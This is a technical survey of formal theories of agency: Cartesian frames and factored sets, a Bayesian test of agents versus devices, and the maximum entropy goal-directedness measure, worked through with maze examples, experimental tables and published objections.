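Alice and Bob choose cake or pie as a team, and Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team. If she commits to not leaving the choice to Bob, the row for that option disappears from her frame, the columns become duplicates, and her frame becomes identical to the team's. The team is therefore also an additive subagent of Alice. The definition compares what agents can bring about, not whether one physically contains another.

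### Four operations

Modellers can build subagents, and reverse the process, with four operations on a matrix:

- Committing deletes rows, so the agent rules out some of its own options.
- Assuming deletes columns, so the modeller rules out some environments, such as the one with the meteor.
- Externalising moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. The modeller sorts the options into groups, the environment picks a group, and the agent has to have an option ready for each group.
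- Internalising moves part of the environment's choice into the agent, as when a team recruits someone who used to be an outsider.

If G sorts the options A into groups, externalising G gives the frame (A/G, G × E, ⋆). Each new option q in A/G selects one old option from every group, and q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e, where b is a group in G and e is in E. The agent's choice can therefore depend on the group, which the environment now chooses. Garrabrant uses this to represent time.

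### Time

In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe has four policies: always 0, always 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef has eight, because he can combine either first digit with any of four ways of responding to Zoe's digit. Zoe's digit is not observable in this frame, even though Yosef sees it before his last move, because he can't make his first digit depend on it.

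Externalising the first digit gives a new frame, which represents Yosef after his first move. Once duplicates are merged, its environments are the four possible pairs of first and second digits. Each of Yosef's options specifies a third digit for every pair, so he has 2⁴ = 16 options. He can no longer control the first digit, but he can observe Zoe's.

The general definition treats each world as a complete history. A moment in time corresponds to a partition T, which groups together histories that agree up to that moment, so later moments have finer partitions. A set of histories is observable *after T* if it is observable in the frame that results from externalising T. Garrabrant proves that, as time passes, the agent never loses an observable set or gains a controllable one.

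The modeller has to supply the sequence of partitions, which already puts the moments in order. The matrix shows only how the agent's powers change over that sequence. Garrabrant thought one might recover more of the order by asking how much an agent could observe while making each of its choices, but he regarded the work on time as barely begun.

### What became of the programme

The mathematics has had some independent scrutiny. The HOL theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules, has checked proofs from the series. Ramana Kumar found a counterexample to a claim in Garrabrant's post on controllable and observable sets. The claim was that an agent with the options of two frames controls a set only if one of those frames already gives it that control. This fails if, for example, one frame can lead only to x and the other only to y. Neither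 frame gives the agent any control, but an agent with the options of both controls whether x or y happens.

Applications are harder to find. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed using frames to study how rational individuals can form irrational groups, since a group with a frame has its own options and can be judged by the same standard as its members. They also wanted to add probabilities over environments, which would let the theory express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that build on Cartesian frames. However, Cartesian frames are the same objects as Chu spaces, which mathematicians were already studying and which appear in other work. *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025), for example, uses Chu spaces in physics to pair an intervention with the context in which it happens. Abel and colleagues' "reference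 frames" are a different idea, whose exact mathematical definition they leave to future work.

Garrabrant soon moved on from Cartesian frames. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he said they had left him unsatisfied because they take the function from A × E to W for granted. Writing A × E assumes that the agent's side and the environment's side can vary independently, and he wanted to derive that independence too.

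His replacement, a *finite factored set*, consists of a finite set of possibilities and a list of questions about them, called factors. Every combination of answers must pick out exactly one possibility. For the four umbrella worlds, the factors could be "umbrella or not?" and "rain or sun?", or they could be "umbrella or not?" and "does the umbrella match the weather?". Choosing between these pairs requires some further criterion.

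Garrabrant looks to statistical independence to tell which variables are more basic. Suppose the person tosses a coin to decide whether to carry the umbrella, and it rains three days in ten. Carrying the umbrella is then independent of the weather, but not of whether the two match, which they do on 30% of days with an umbrella and 70% of days without one. This favours treating umbrella and weather as basic and the match as derived from them. If it rained exactly half the time, the umbrella would be independent of both, and the probabilities would not favour either choice. Garrabrant also links being more basic with being earlier, and so hopes to infer an order in time from data instead of assuming one.

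Garrabrant expected much of the theory of frames to carry over. For instance, a subagent becomes a part whose choices give no further information about the world once you know what the whole agent does. A team member who affects the outside only through the team's official decisions fits this description. But the new definition still holds if you swap the subagent with the world, and Garrabrant admitted that something may have been lost. When Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would fix this, Garrabrant said he would rather not have to decide which things are agents.

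Garrabrant also said that factored sets had left him more confused about how to define an agent. His usual definition had been that "agency is time travel", because the future affects the past through an agent's predictions. A theory that explains the real order of events leaves less room for that idea. He suggested, as "a vague hope", that an agent might instead be a place where two orderings of events differ. For someone planning dinner, the meal comes before the drive to the shop because it is the reason for the drive, but in physics the drive comes first.

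## Agents and devices compared by Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues give an observer a way to decide from behaviour alone whether a system is an agent, a question Garrabrant preferred to leave open. The observer compares descriptions of the system as a *device*, which follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, with descriptions of it as an agent, which has a goal and mostly does whatever best achieves it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. This probability is high if goals predict the system's outputs better than direct rules do.

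"Agents and Devices" calls this a relative definition of agency. It argues that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a device, so the probability that a system is an agent expresses how much sense it makes for an observer with particular background knowledge to call it one.

### The construction

At each step t, the system receives an input x_t and returns an output y_t. x and y denote the full sequences of inputs and outputs over T steps.

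The calculation starts with devices. A device d gives a probability for each possible output after each history, and multiplying these over all the steps gives d(y | x), the probability of the whole output sequence. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, and so takes a weighted average, or *mixture*:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x),

where w_d is the weight of device d before any evidence, and the weights add up to 1.

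A device is the same mathematical object as a policy. What makes something an agent in this theory is that the observer describes its policy indirectly, through a utility function u. Given u and a model of the environment, the observer works out the value of each action, which is the expected utility from then on, with later utility discounted. Let Y be the set of all actions and Y*_t the set of best actions at step t. A perfect agent picks one of the best actions at random. To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues add an error rate ε:

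π_{u,ε}(y_t | history) = (1 − ε)/|Y*_t| if y_t is a best action, and ε/(|Y| − |Y*_t|) if it is not.

The observer does not know the error rate either, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the system took a best action on T⁺ of the T steps and some other action on the remaining T⁻, averaging over ε gives

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^{T⁺} ε^{T⁻} dε = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. Multiplying this by 1/|Y*_t| for each step with a best action and by 1/(|Y| − |Y*_t|) for each of the others gives π_u(y | x), the probability of the outputs if the system is pursuing u. A second mixture then averages over goals:

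M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x).

Finally, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a prior probability of ½ each. The halves cancel in Bayes's rule, which leaves

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)].

Suppose the mouse in the maze has a sense of smell that is always accurate. It makes ten turns, five with the smell on the left and five with the smell on the right, and follows the smell every time. If finding cheese is the only goal considered, T = T⁺ = 10 and M_g = 1/11. The devices are rules under which the mouse turns toward the smell with one fixed probability when it is on the left and another when it is on the right, with all values equally likely. Each side contributes ∫₀¹ p⁵ dp = 1/6, so M_d = 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 36/47, or about 0.77. After a hundred such turns, it would be 0.96.

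Both mixtures include the policy of always following the smell. The goal does better because it has one unknown number, the error rate, for both situations, while the devices have two. This is close to Bennett's condition that a goal should unite responses to different inputs.

The formula also gives 0.77 to a mouse that avoids the cheese on all ten turns. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese but always errs predicts this behaviour perfectly, and the uniform prior gives error rates near 1 as much weight as error rates near 0. The effect is much weaker with four possible moves, because there are usually several wrong moves and it is harder to predict which one the mouse will make. A prior that favoured low error rates would weaken it further.

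### Experiments in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. They considered only four goals, one for reaching each balloon, and weighted them equally. They used the full map to calculate the best moves for each goal.

Their devices respond to two things, the last move and the kind of cell in front of the triangle (wall, empty or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of the four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, of them. The device mixture covers all of these and their noisy versions. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made move i on n_i of them, the context contributes a factor of

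3! · n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!.

Six visits with the same move each time contribute 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 for guessing.

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory under each mixture, in natural logarithms. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The odds follow from the difference between the two numbers, and a difference of 1 changes them by a factor of about 2.7.

| Trajectory | Devices | Agents | Approximate odds |
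|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Turning at walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | 31 million to 1 for device |
| Changing balloons, one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| Changing balloons, goal may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
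| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

Running in circles is easy to describe as the behavior of a device, because a few contexts recur and each is followed by the same move every time. The balloons don't help predict the moves. Guessing each of the 25 moves at random would score 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7, which is better than the agent mixture's 37.48 (lower is better).

The comparison favors an agent over a device for both routes to a balloon, but more strongly for the indirect one. On that route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is so hard to reach that reaching it counts more as evidence for an agent than the detours count against one. The direct route was efficient but also fairly easy to describe as the behavior of a device, which lowered the odds in favor of an agent.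 The odds therefore do not measure how efficiently a system pursues its goal.

Because the triangle turns at each wall, an onlooker may think it wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues think this appearance of agency fades once we see the simple rule behind the movement. Their calculation doesn't quite establish this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals it included. It shows that the rule predicts the path better than a desire for balloons does, as most people would expect.

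In the most revealing trajectory, the triangle sets off toward one balloon and then changes course for another. With fixed goals, the device mixture wins easily because no single balloon explains this path well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum observed that people often change goals midway, so Orseau and colleagues then use a *switching prior*, which gives the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t. If the agent never changes its goal, this prior lowers the agent mixture's score by at most ln(t + 1), or about 4 after 60 steps. On this trajectory, it raises the score by almost 62. The triangle's moves and the device mixture are the same in both rows of the table, but the odds change from a trillion to one for "device" to 700 trillion to one for "agent". The odds therefore depend heavily on which hypotheses are included, and even odds this large don't establish near certainty.

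For random movement, the posterior probability of "device" is 0.92, even though guessing would score about 138.6 over the 100 steps, better than either mixture. The method assumes that every trajectory comes from either an agent or a device, so one of them comes out as more probable even when both predict badly.

The experimenter chose the triangle's moves in all these tests. The results therefore show that the method gives the answers its designers expected on a handful of clear cases, but not that it can identify agents among systems whose workings are unknown. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the method's classifications with human judgements, which would be a harder test.

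The agent descriptions use the whole map, while the devices respond only to the last move and the cell in front. If the devices had included short rules about position, such as "go right as far as column ten, then up", the straight route might have been easier to explain without a goal. The experiments also assume that an agent knows the maze. If a triangle wrongly believed a corridor was blocked, it would take a sensible detour, and the calculation would count many of its steps as random errors. The general theory can handle such beliefs by letting the environment model be a mixture that the agent updates as it learns, but the maze experiments don't use that feature.

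### Considering every program

The result depends heavily on which hypotheses are listed, so it is natural to try to include all of them. Orseau and colleagues describe a version in which the devices are all the programs that could produce the outputs, weighted by length using Solomonoff's prior, as in AIXI. If some device d* of length ℓ describes the system correctly, then M_d ≥ 2^−ℓ · d*, so the mixture's total loss is never more than ℓ bits worse than that of d*, however long the trajectory. They suggest the same prior for goals, which would amount to reversing AIXI by inferring reward from behaviour.

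But a list that includes every program also includes planners. Consider a program that reads a utility function, calculates the best actions and produces them with the right error rate. Call it an *interpreter*, and let its length be c bits. Adding the interpreter to a goal of length ℓ(u) produces a device of length ℓ(u) + c with exactly the same behaviour. Every agent description therefore has a device counterpart with at least 2^−c times its weight, which means that

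M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−c · M_g(y | x), and so P(agent | x, y) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^−c).

However much evidence there is, the probability of "agent" can't exceed a limit that depends on c. The limit is about 0.999 if c is 10 bits and ⅔ if c is 1 bit. In a programming language with planning built in, c could be close to zero and the limit close to ½.

The translation from devices to agents is also short, because the contrived goals from the triviality problem turn any deterministic device into an agent. So the agent mixture can't give the observed behavior a much lower probability than the device mixture does either, apart from a small reduction for the unknown error rate.

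Differences of this kind are normally harmless. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) explains that a universal machine can run any other machine's programs if it is first given a description of that machine, so changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length. In ordinary prediction, the evidence eventually outweighs those bits. Here, however, the quantity of interest is the difference between two description lengths, which may be no larger than that fixed number of bits. The choice of language could then determine whether the system counts as an agent.

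### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues answer the interpreter problem with the *speed prior*, which penalises programs for being slow as well as for being long. Schmidhuber, who proposed it, explains in *The New AI* that it is based on the fastest way of describing something instead of the shortest. Filan and colleagues compare two versions. Up to a constant factor in the second, they are

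S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^−|p| / t(p, x) and S_Fast(x) = Σ_p 2^−2|p| / t(p, x),

where x is now the sequence to be predicted, p ranges over the programs that print it, |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. In both, doubling the running time costs one bit.

This penalizes devices that imitate agents. A crude planner that tries every sequence of 20 moves, with four options per move, has to examine 4²⁰ sequences (about a trillion), which adds about 40 bits to its penalty. The agent description avoids this penalty because it only names the goal, and the planning is part of the observer's formula. So an agent description can now score better than its device counterpart by a margin that grows with the difficulty of the planning, which fits the intuition behind the AlphaGo example.

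The speed prior is also computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but this is little help in practice. Filan and colleagues show that, in general, S_Fast takes exponential time to compute and S_Kt takes doubly exponential time.

Orseau and colleagues point out that leaving planning time unpenalized creates a new problem. If the goals include contrived ones, any slow device can be redescribed as an agent whose goal is to produce that device's outputs. The redescription is about as long as the device but carries no penalty for running time, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on goals, from 2^−ℓ(u) to 2^−2ℓ(u).

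Whether this doubling works depends on which speed prior the devices have. Ignoring constants, a device of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a penalty of ℓ + log₂ t bits under S_Kt. Its contrived goal has a penalty of 2ℓ bits, so the device is favoured unless it is very slow for its length. Under S_Fast, the device's penalty is 2ℓ + log₂ t bits, so the contrived goal is still favoured by log₂ t bits. The doubling also adds 50 bits to the penalty for a natural goal that takes 50 bits to state. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two only as an example and do not derive it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead avoids contrived goals by restricting utility functions to variables other than the system's own actions.

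In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the *only* optimal policy for some combination of a goal and an environment that the system supposedly believes itself to be in. For any deterministic policy, they imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. They call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope that agents behave in some special way that an observer could test for. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they object that Orseau and colleagues assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start.

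Like the triviality problem, the theorem rules out counting a system as an agent merely because it is optimal for something. But when descriptions are weighted and compared, one with a contrived goal can still score lower because it is long. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework can't rank attributions of beliefs and goals, and they doubt that the contrived ones would often be useful. Still, their result means that only the weights can separate agents from devices, and the interpreter and the speed prior show how hard it is to choose weights that don't settle the answer in advance.

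Even with a perfect choice of weights, the observer would still have to supply the boundary, the inputs and outputs, and a model of the environment in which to work out the best actions. In the maze, Orseau and colleagues drew the boundary around the triangle, leaving the person who chose its moves outside.

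## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The odds that Orseau and colleagues calculate depend on the weights of rival descriptions. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt avoid choosing such weights by comparing a goal only with chance. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. It is always relative to a stated goal or set of possible goals, so the same mouse can score high for cheese and zero for warmth.

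### What a goal predicts

An observer who thinks that a mouse wants cheese needs to know how such a mouse would behave if it were only moderately good at finding cheese. If the observer predicted that the mouse would always find the cheese, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis that it wants cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat each level of success separately. A level is *attainable* if some policy has that expected utility, and usually many policies do. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse finds it four times in five. It might follow the smell with probability 0.8 on both sides. Or it might always follow the smell to the left but only six times in ten to the right, which also gives a success rate of 80%. Nothing in "it wants cheese and gets it four times in five" suggests a weakness on the right. The principle of maximum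 entropy, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, tells the observer to predict the most random policy that reaches the given level. The even-handed policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats per turn and the lopsided one has 0.34, so the observer should predict the even-handed one. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

The maximum entropy prediction is also the safest, in the sense that it has the smallest worst-case expected loss. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts, and the observer's loss is the negative log-likelihood of what happens. In the maze, the even-handed prediction loses an average of 0.50 nats per turn for any mouse with an 80% success rate. Predicting the lopsided policy would lose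 only 0.34 nats if the mouse followed it, but the loss would be infinite if the mouse ever ignored a smell on the left.

The entropy in question is *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the system's decisions, given what it knows when it makes them:

H_π(D ‖ Pa_D) = −Σ_D E_π[log π(D | Pa_D)],

where the sum runs over the decisions D, and Pa_D, the parents of D in the causal graph, are the variables that the decision can depend on. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of whole trajectories would also include the environment's randomness. An observer who maximised that would expect a mouse to prefer a gusty corridor to a calm one, merely because gusts make its path harder to predict.

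### The score

Let Π_U be the set of most-random policies for a utility function U, taken over all attainable levels of expected utility. The MEG of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where |dom(D)| is the number of options at decision D. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the choice that the system makes, and the second measures how well a uniform guess predicts it. The expectation averages over the situations and choices that arise under the system's own policy. The maximum then selects the level of competence at which the goal predicts best.

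To calculate the score of the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For a single decision, the most random policy at each level between the worst and the best has the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the mouse observes and β is the *rationality parameter*. If β is 0, the policy is random. As β increases, the policy picks the better action more often, and if β is negative it favours the worse one. Here the probability of turning toward the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess scores ln ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats.

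For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best prediction has an infinite β and assigns probability 1 to every turn the mouse makes, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse with a 90% success rate scores 0.37. Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% therefore adds almost as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 90%.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Over ten independent runs, the 80% mouse accumulates 1.9 nats on average, or odds of about 7 to 1. The perfect mouse reaches 1,024 to 1. But a random policy is a weak baseline, because a simple mechanical rule might predict the same turns just as well as the goal. MEG omits the comparison with such rules that Orseau and colleagues make.

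### Three properties

First, replacing U with aU + b, for any nonzero a, leaves the score unchanged. The most random policy that reaches level u of the old function is also the most random policy that reaches level au + b of the new one, so both functions have the same set of predictions. This matters because the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary.

MEG adapts Brian Ziebart's *maximum causal entropy* approach to inverse reinforcement learning. Inserting a known utility function directly into Ziebart's formula amounts to fixing β at 1, which makes the result depend on the scale of the payoffs. The average log-probability for a perfect mouse is then −0.13 with payoffs of ±1 and −0.018 with payoffs of ±2, so the mouse seems more goal-directed even though its behavior is the same. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, doubling the payoffs lowers the average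 from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. MEG avoids this by adjusting β, which halves when the payoffs double.

Because the invariance allows a to be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that both records are equally unlikely to be accidents. For readers who find it unnatural, they suggest multiplying the score by the sign of E_π[U] − E_unif[U], the difference between the system's expected utility and that of a random policy. The mouse that avoids cheese then scores −0.69.

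The second property concerns the range of the score:

0 ≤ MEG_U(π) ≤ Σ_D log |dom(D)|.

The score can't be negative because the uniform policy always belongs to Π_U, as the most random way to reach its own level of utility, and predicting with it gives exactly 0. The upper limit holds because no log-probability can exceed 0. A random policy scores 0, and a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst reaches the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from long and short tasks are not directly comparable. A policy can also score 0 without being random. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, as a random mouse does, so it scores 0 for cheese despite being perfectly predictable.

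Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect. If no decision has a causal path to the variables that determine U, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, which predicts the system's decisions no better than chance. For example, a mouse in a maze scores 0 for the goal of good weather tomorrow, however regular its movements are.

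### Unknown goals

Often the observer has no particular utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. They therefore take the highest score over a class of utility functions. One way to specify the class is to name a set of *target variables* T and allow every function of T, which gives the score MEG_T.

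If T is only whether the mouse gets the cheese, the class effectively contains three functions, which rank getting it above missing it, below missing it, or equal to missing it. Other choices of T can give quite different results. The table shows the scores of five mice for three choices of T.

| Policy | Gets the cheese or not | Arm entered | Arm entered and location of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
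| Always follows the smell | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the smell | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Follows the smell four times in five | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always follows it left, six times in ten right | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

In the last column, every deterministic policy has the maximum score. The triviality problem returns because the arm reveals what the mouse did and the location of the cheese reveals what it smelled, so a utility function of both can reward any policy for its own outputs. The score in this column is ln 2 minus the policy's entropy, so it measures only how predictable the mouse is.

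It therefore isn't always enough to keep the system's own actions out of T, as MacDermott and colleagues do, because other variables may record them. Excluding the system's inputs as well would rule out too much. As they point out, an agent that carries out instructions pursues different outcomes on different occasions, and its goal-directedness is fully visible only if T includes the instruction. So the observer has to judge in each case whether the targets describe a plausible goal or merely restate the policy.

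Target variables also allow a theorem about means and ends. Suppose that a set of variables S *d-separates* the decisions D from T, meaning that S blocks every path in the causal graph along which information could pass between them. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

The proof replaces each utility function of T with a function of S, U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) · U_T(t), which is the expected utility of T given S = s. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction made with a utility function of T can also be made with one of S. For example, if finding cheese raises a mouse's chance of surviving the night from 0.5 to 0.9, U_S assigns 0.9 to finding cheese and 0.5 to missing it. A mouse that finds cheese four times in five has a maximum entropy goal-directedness of 0.19 with respect to both cheese and survival, so we cannot tell from its turns which it ultimately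 wants.

MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate aims *pseudo-terminal goals*. The theorem means that an observer does not have to follow a system's effects far into the future. If the state of the world tomorrow screens off next week from today's decisions, a system that is goal-directed toward next week is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow. The theorem depends on this blocking condition. The arm that the mouse enters also lies between its turn and the cheese, but the mouse that follows the smell scores 0 for the arm and 0.69 for the cheese. The cheese's location affects both the turn and the outcome by routes that bypass the arm, so the mouse sometimes needs the left arm and sometimes the right.

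### Computing the score

In a Markov decision process, one most-random policy exists for each attainable level of utility, and all of them have the same form as in the maze. The only change is that the value of an action must include its later consequences. *Soft value iteration* calculates these values backward from the last step n:

Q_n(d | s) = E[U_n | d, s],

Q_t(d | s) = E[U_t + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(d′ | S_{t+1})) | d, s] for t < n.

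Here S_{t+1} is the next state. The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed maximum. When β is large, it is close to the value of the best next action, and when β is small and positive, it includes a substantial bonus for keeping several options open. The predicted policy takes each action d with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_t(d | s)).

It remains to find the best β. As β increases, the predictive accuracy changes at the rate

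E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U],

the gap between the system's expected utility and that of the predicted policy. If the system does better than predicted, β is too low. The algorithm therefore repeats three operations: run soft value iteration, measure the gap, and change β in proportion to it. For the 80% mouse, the gap is 0.6 at β = 0. With a step size of 1, β goes from 0 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68 and approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Accuracy is a concave function of β, with a single peak, so the search cannot settle on a false one. For a perfect policy the best β is infinite, and the score approaches its true value without ever reaching it.

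The gap formula implies that, in a decision process, a policy affects the known-goal score only through its expected utility, so how the system achieves that utility makes no difference. The even-handed mouse and the lopsided one therefore both score 0.19 for cheese.

When the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

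### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent receives +10 for each step on the goal square, −10 for each step on a cliff square and −1 for any other step. The algorithm for unknown goals searched over utility functions of the agent's position.

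The first experiment gave otherwise optimal policies an error rate ε, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Error rate ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall nearly to 0 as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But with an error rate of only 0.1, the official reward predicts the policy far less well than some other utility function does. This is probably because slips near the cliff greatly reduce the expected reward, bringing it closer to that of a random policy, and the known-goal score depends only on expected reward. The network can instead find a utility function that fits the squares the policy actually visits.

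In the second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. The ranges extend two standard errors or deviations on each side and come from repeated runs with different random starting points for the network.

| Squares in goal region | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
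| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-goal score decreases as the task becomes easier, but it decreases only up to three squares and rises slightly at four. The top row also shows that the search gives only a lower bound. The best utility function for predicting the policy should score at least as high as the official reward, provided the network can represent that reward, but the search reached only 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the official reward.

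An easier goal should score lower because achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. For a smaller example, suppose a mouse always enters the first of four rooms. If only that room has cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts the choice with certainty, and the mouse scores ln 4, or 1.39. If the second room also has cheese, a mouse that wants cheese could enter either, so the best prediction gives each a probability of ½ and the score falls to ln 2, or 0.69. The score is 0.29 with cheese in three rooms and 0 with cheese in all four.

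The unknown-goal score stays at 1.39 throughout because the hypothesis that the mouse wants to be in the first room always predicts its actions perfectly. Similarly, in CliffWorld, the optimal policy consistently headed for the nearest goal squares even when four were available, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the official reward did.

### Limits of the measure

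The choice of variables affects the score most. A poor choice can let contrived goals back in, and it can also hide real ones. If a system is strongly directed toward something nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low. Dividing an outcome into twenty categories instead of two can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a system with a low score may still be goal-directed, because the score shows only a lack of evidence. They also warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would reveal little, because the text is its action.

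MEG also measures a system's goal-directedness only in the situations the system normally encounters. Two mice whose policies differ only at the first fork may have very different scores if one enters a wing full of cheese and the other an empty wing. Conversely, if the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that likes the left arm behave identically. Moving the cheese would make their behavior differ. The paper suggests that scoring systems under such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this to future work.

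An observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under assumptions such as full observability and perfect generalisation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

The observer must also be able to run other policies in the system's environment, because the predictions depend on how well those policies would have done. Recorded behaviour can replace the full policy when averaging over the system's choices, but it doesn't provide this information. The calculation may be intractable for a large environment. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, so the experiments do not show whether the method would work on anything complicated.

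### Objections from missing cheese, black holes and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They test MEG with variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They conclude that, under this definition, any agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence.

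The theorem about causal influence implies the opposite, since the mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this score in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. Their scores are equal, but they are at the bottom of a scale that runs to 0.69 for a two-way choice. The objection would work only against a measure that divided the score by the highest one attainable in the same environment, which MEG does not do. The theorem also applies to their example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, as they acknowledge it may.

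A mouse that wants cheese when there is none and a mouse that doesn't care about cheese both score 0, so MEG can't distinguish wanting something from being able to get it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy of first estimating a system's capabilities and then comparing its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow.

Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They doubt whether the theorem still applies, because the mouse's choices lead to different states, even if those states all have the same utility. Read literally, the theorem requires that the graph contain no path from the decision to the variables that determine utility, and a modeller might well draw one here. But the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. This holds for the black hole however the modeller draws the graph, so the score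 is still 0. It could be positive only for a different goal, whose utility function gave different values to, say, falling in from the left and falling in from the right.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's third case, two mice smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a cycle, which MEG does not allow. They argue that the usual fixes from game theory require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate or compete, and that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it must also work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

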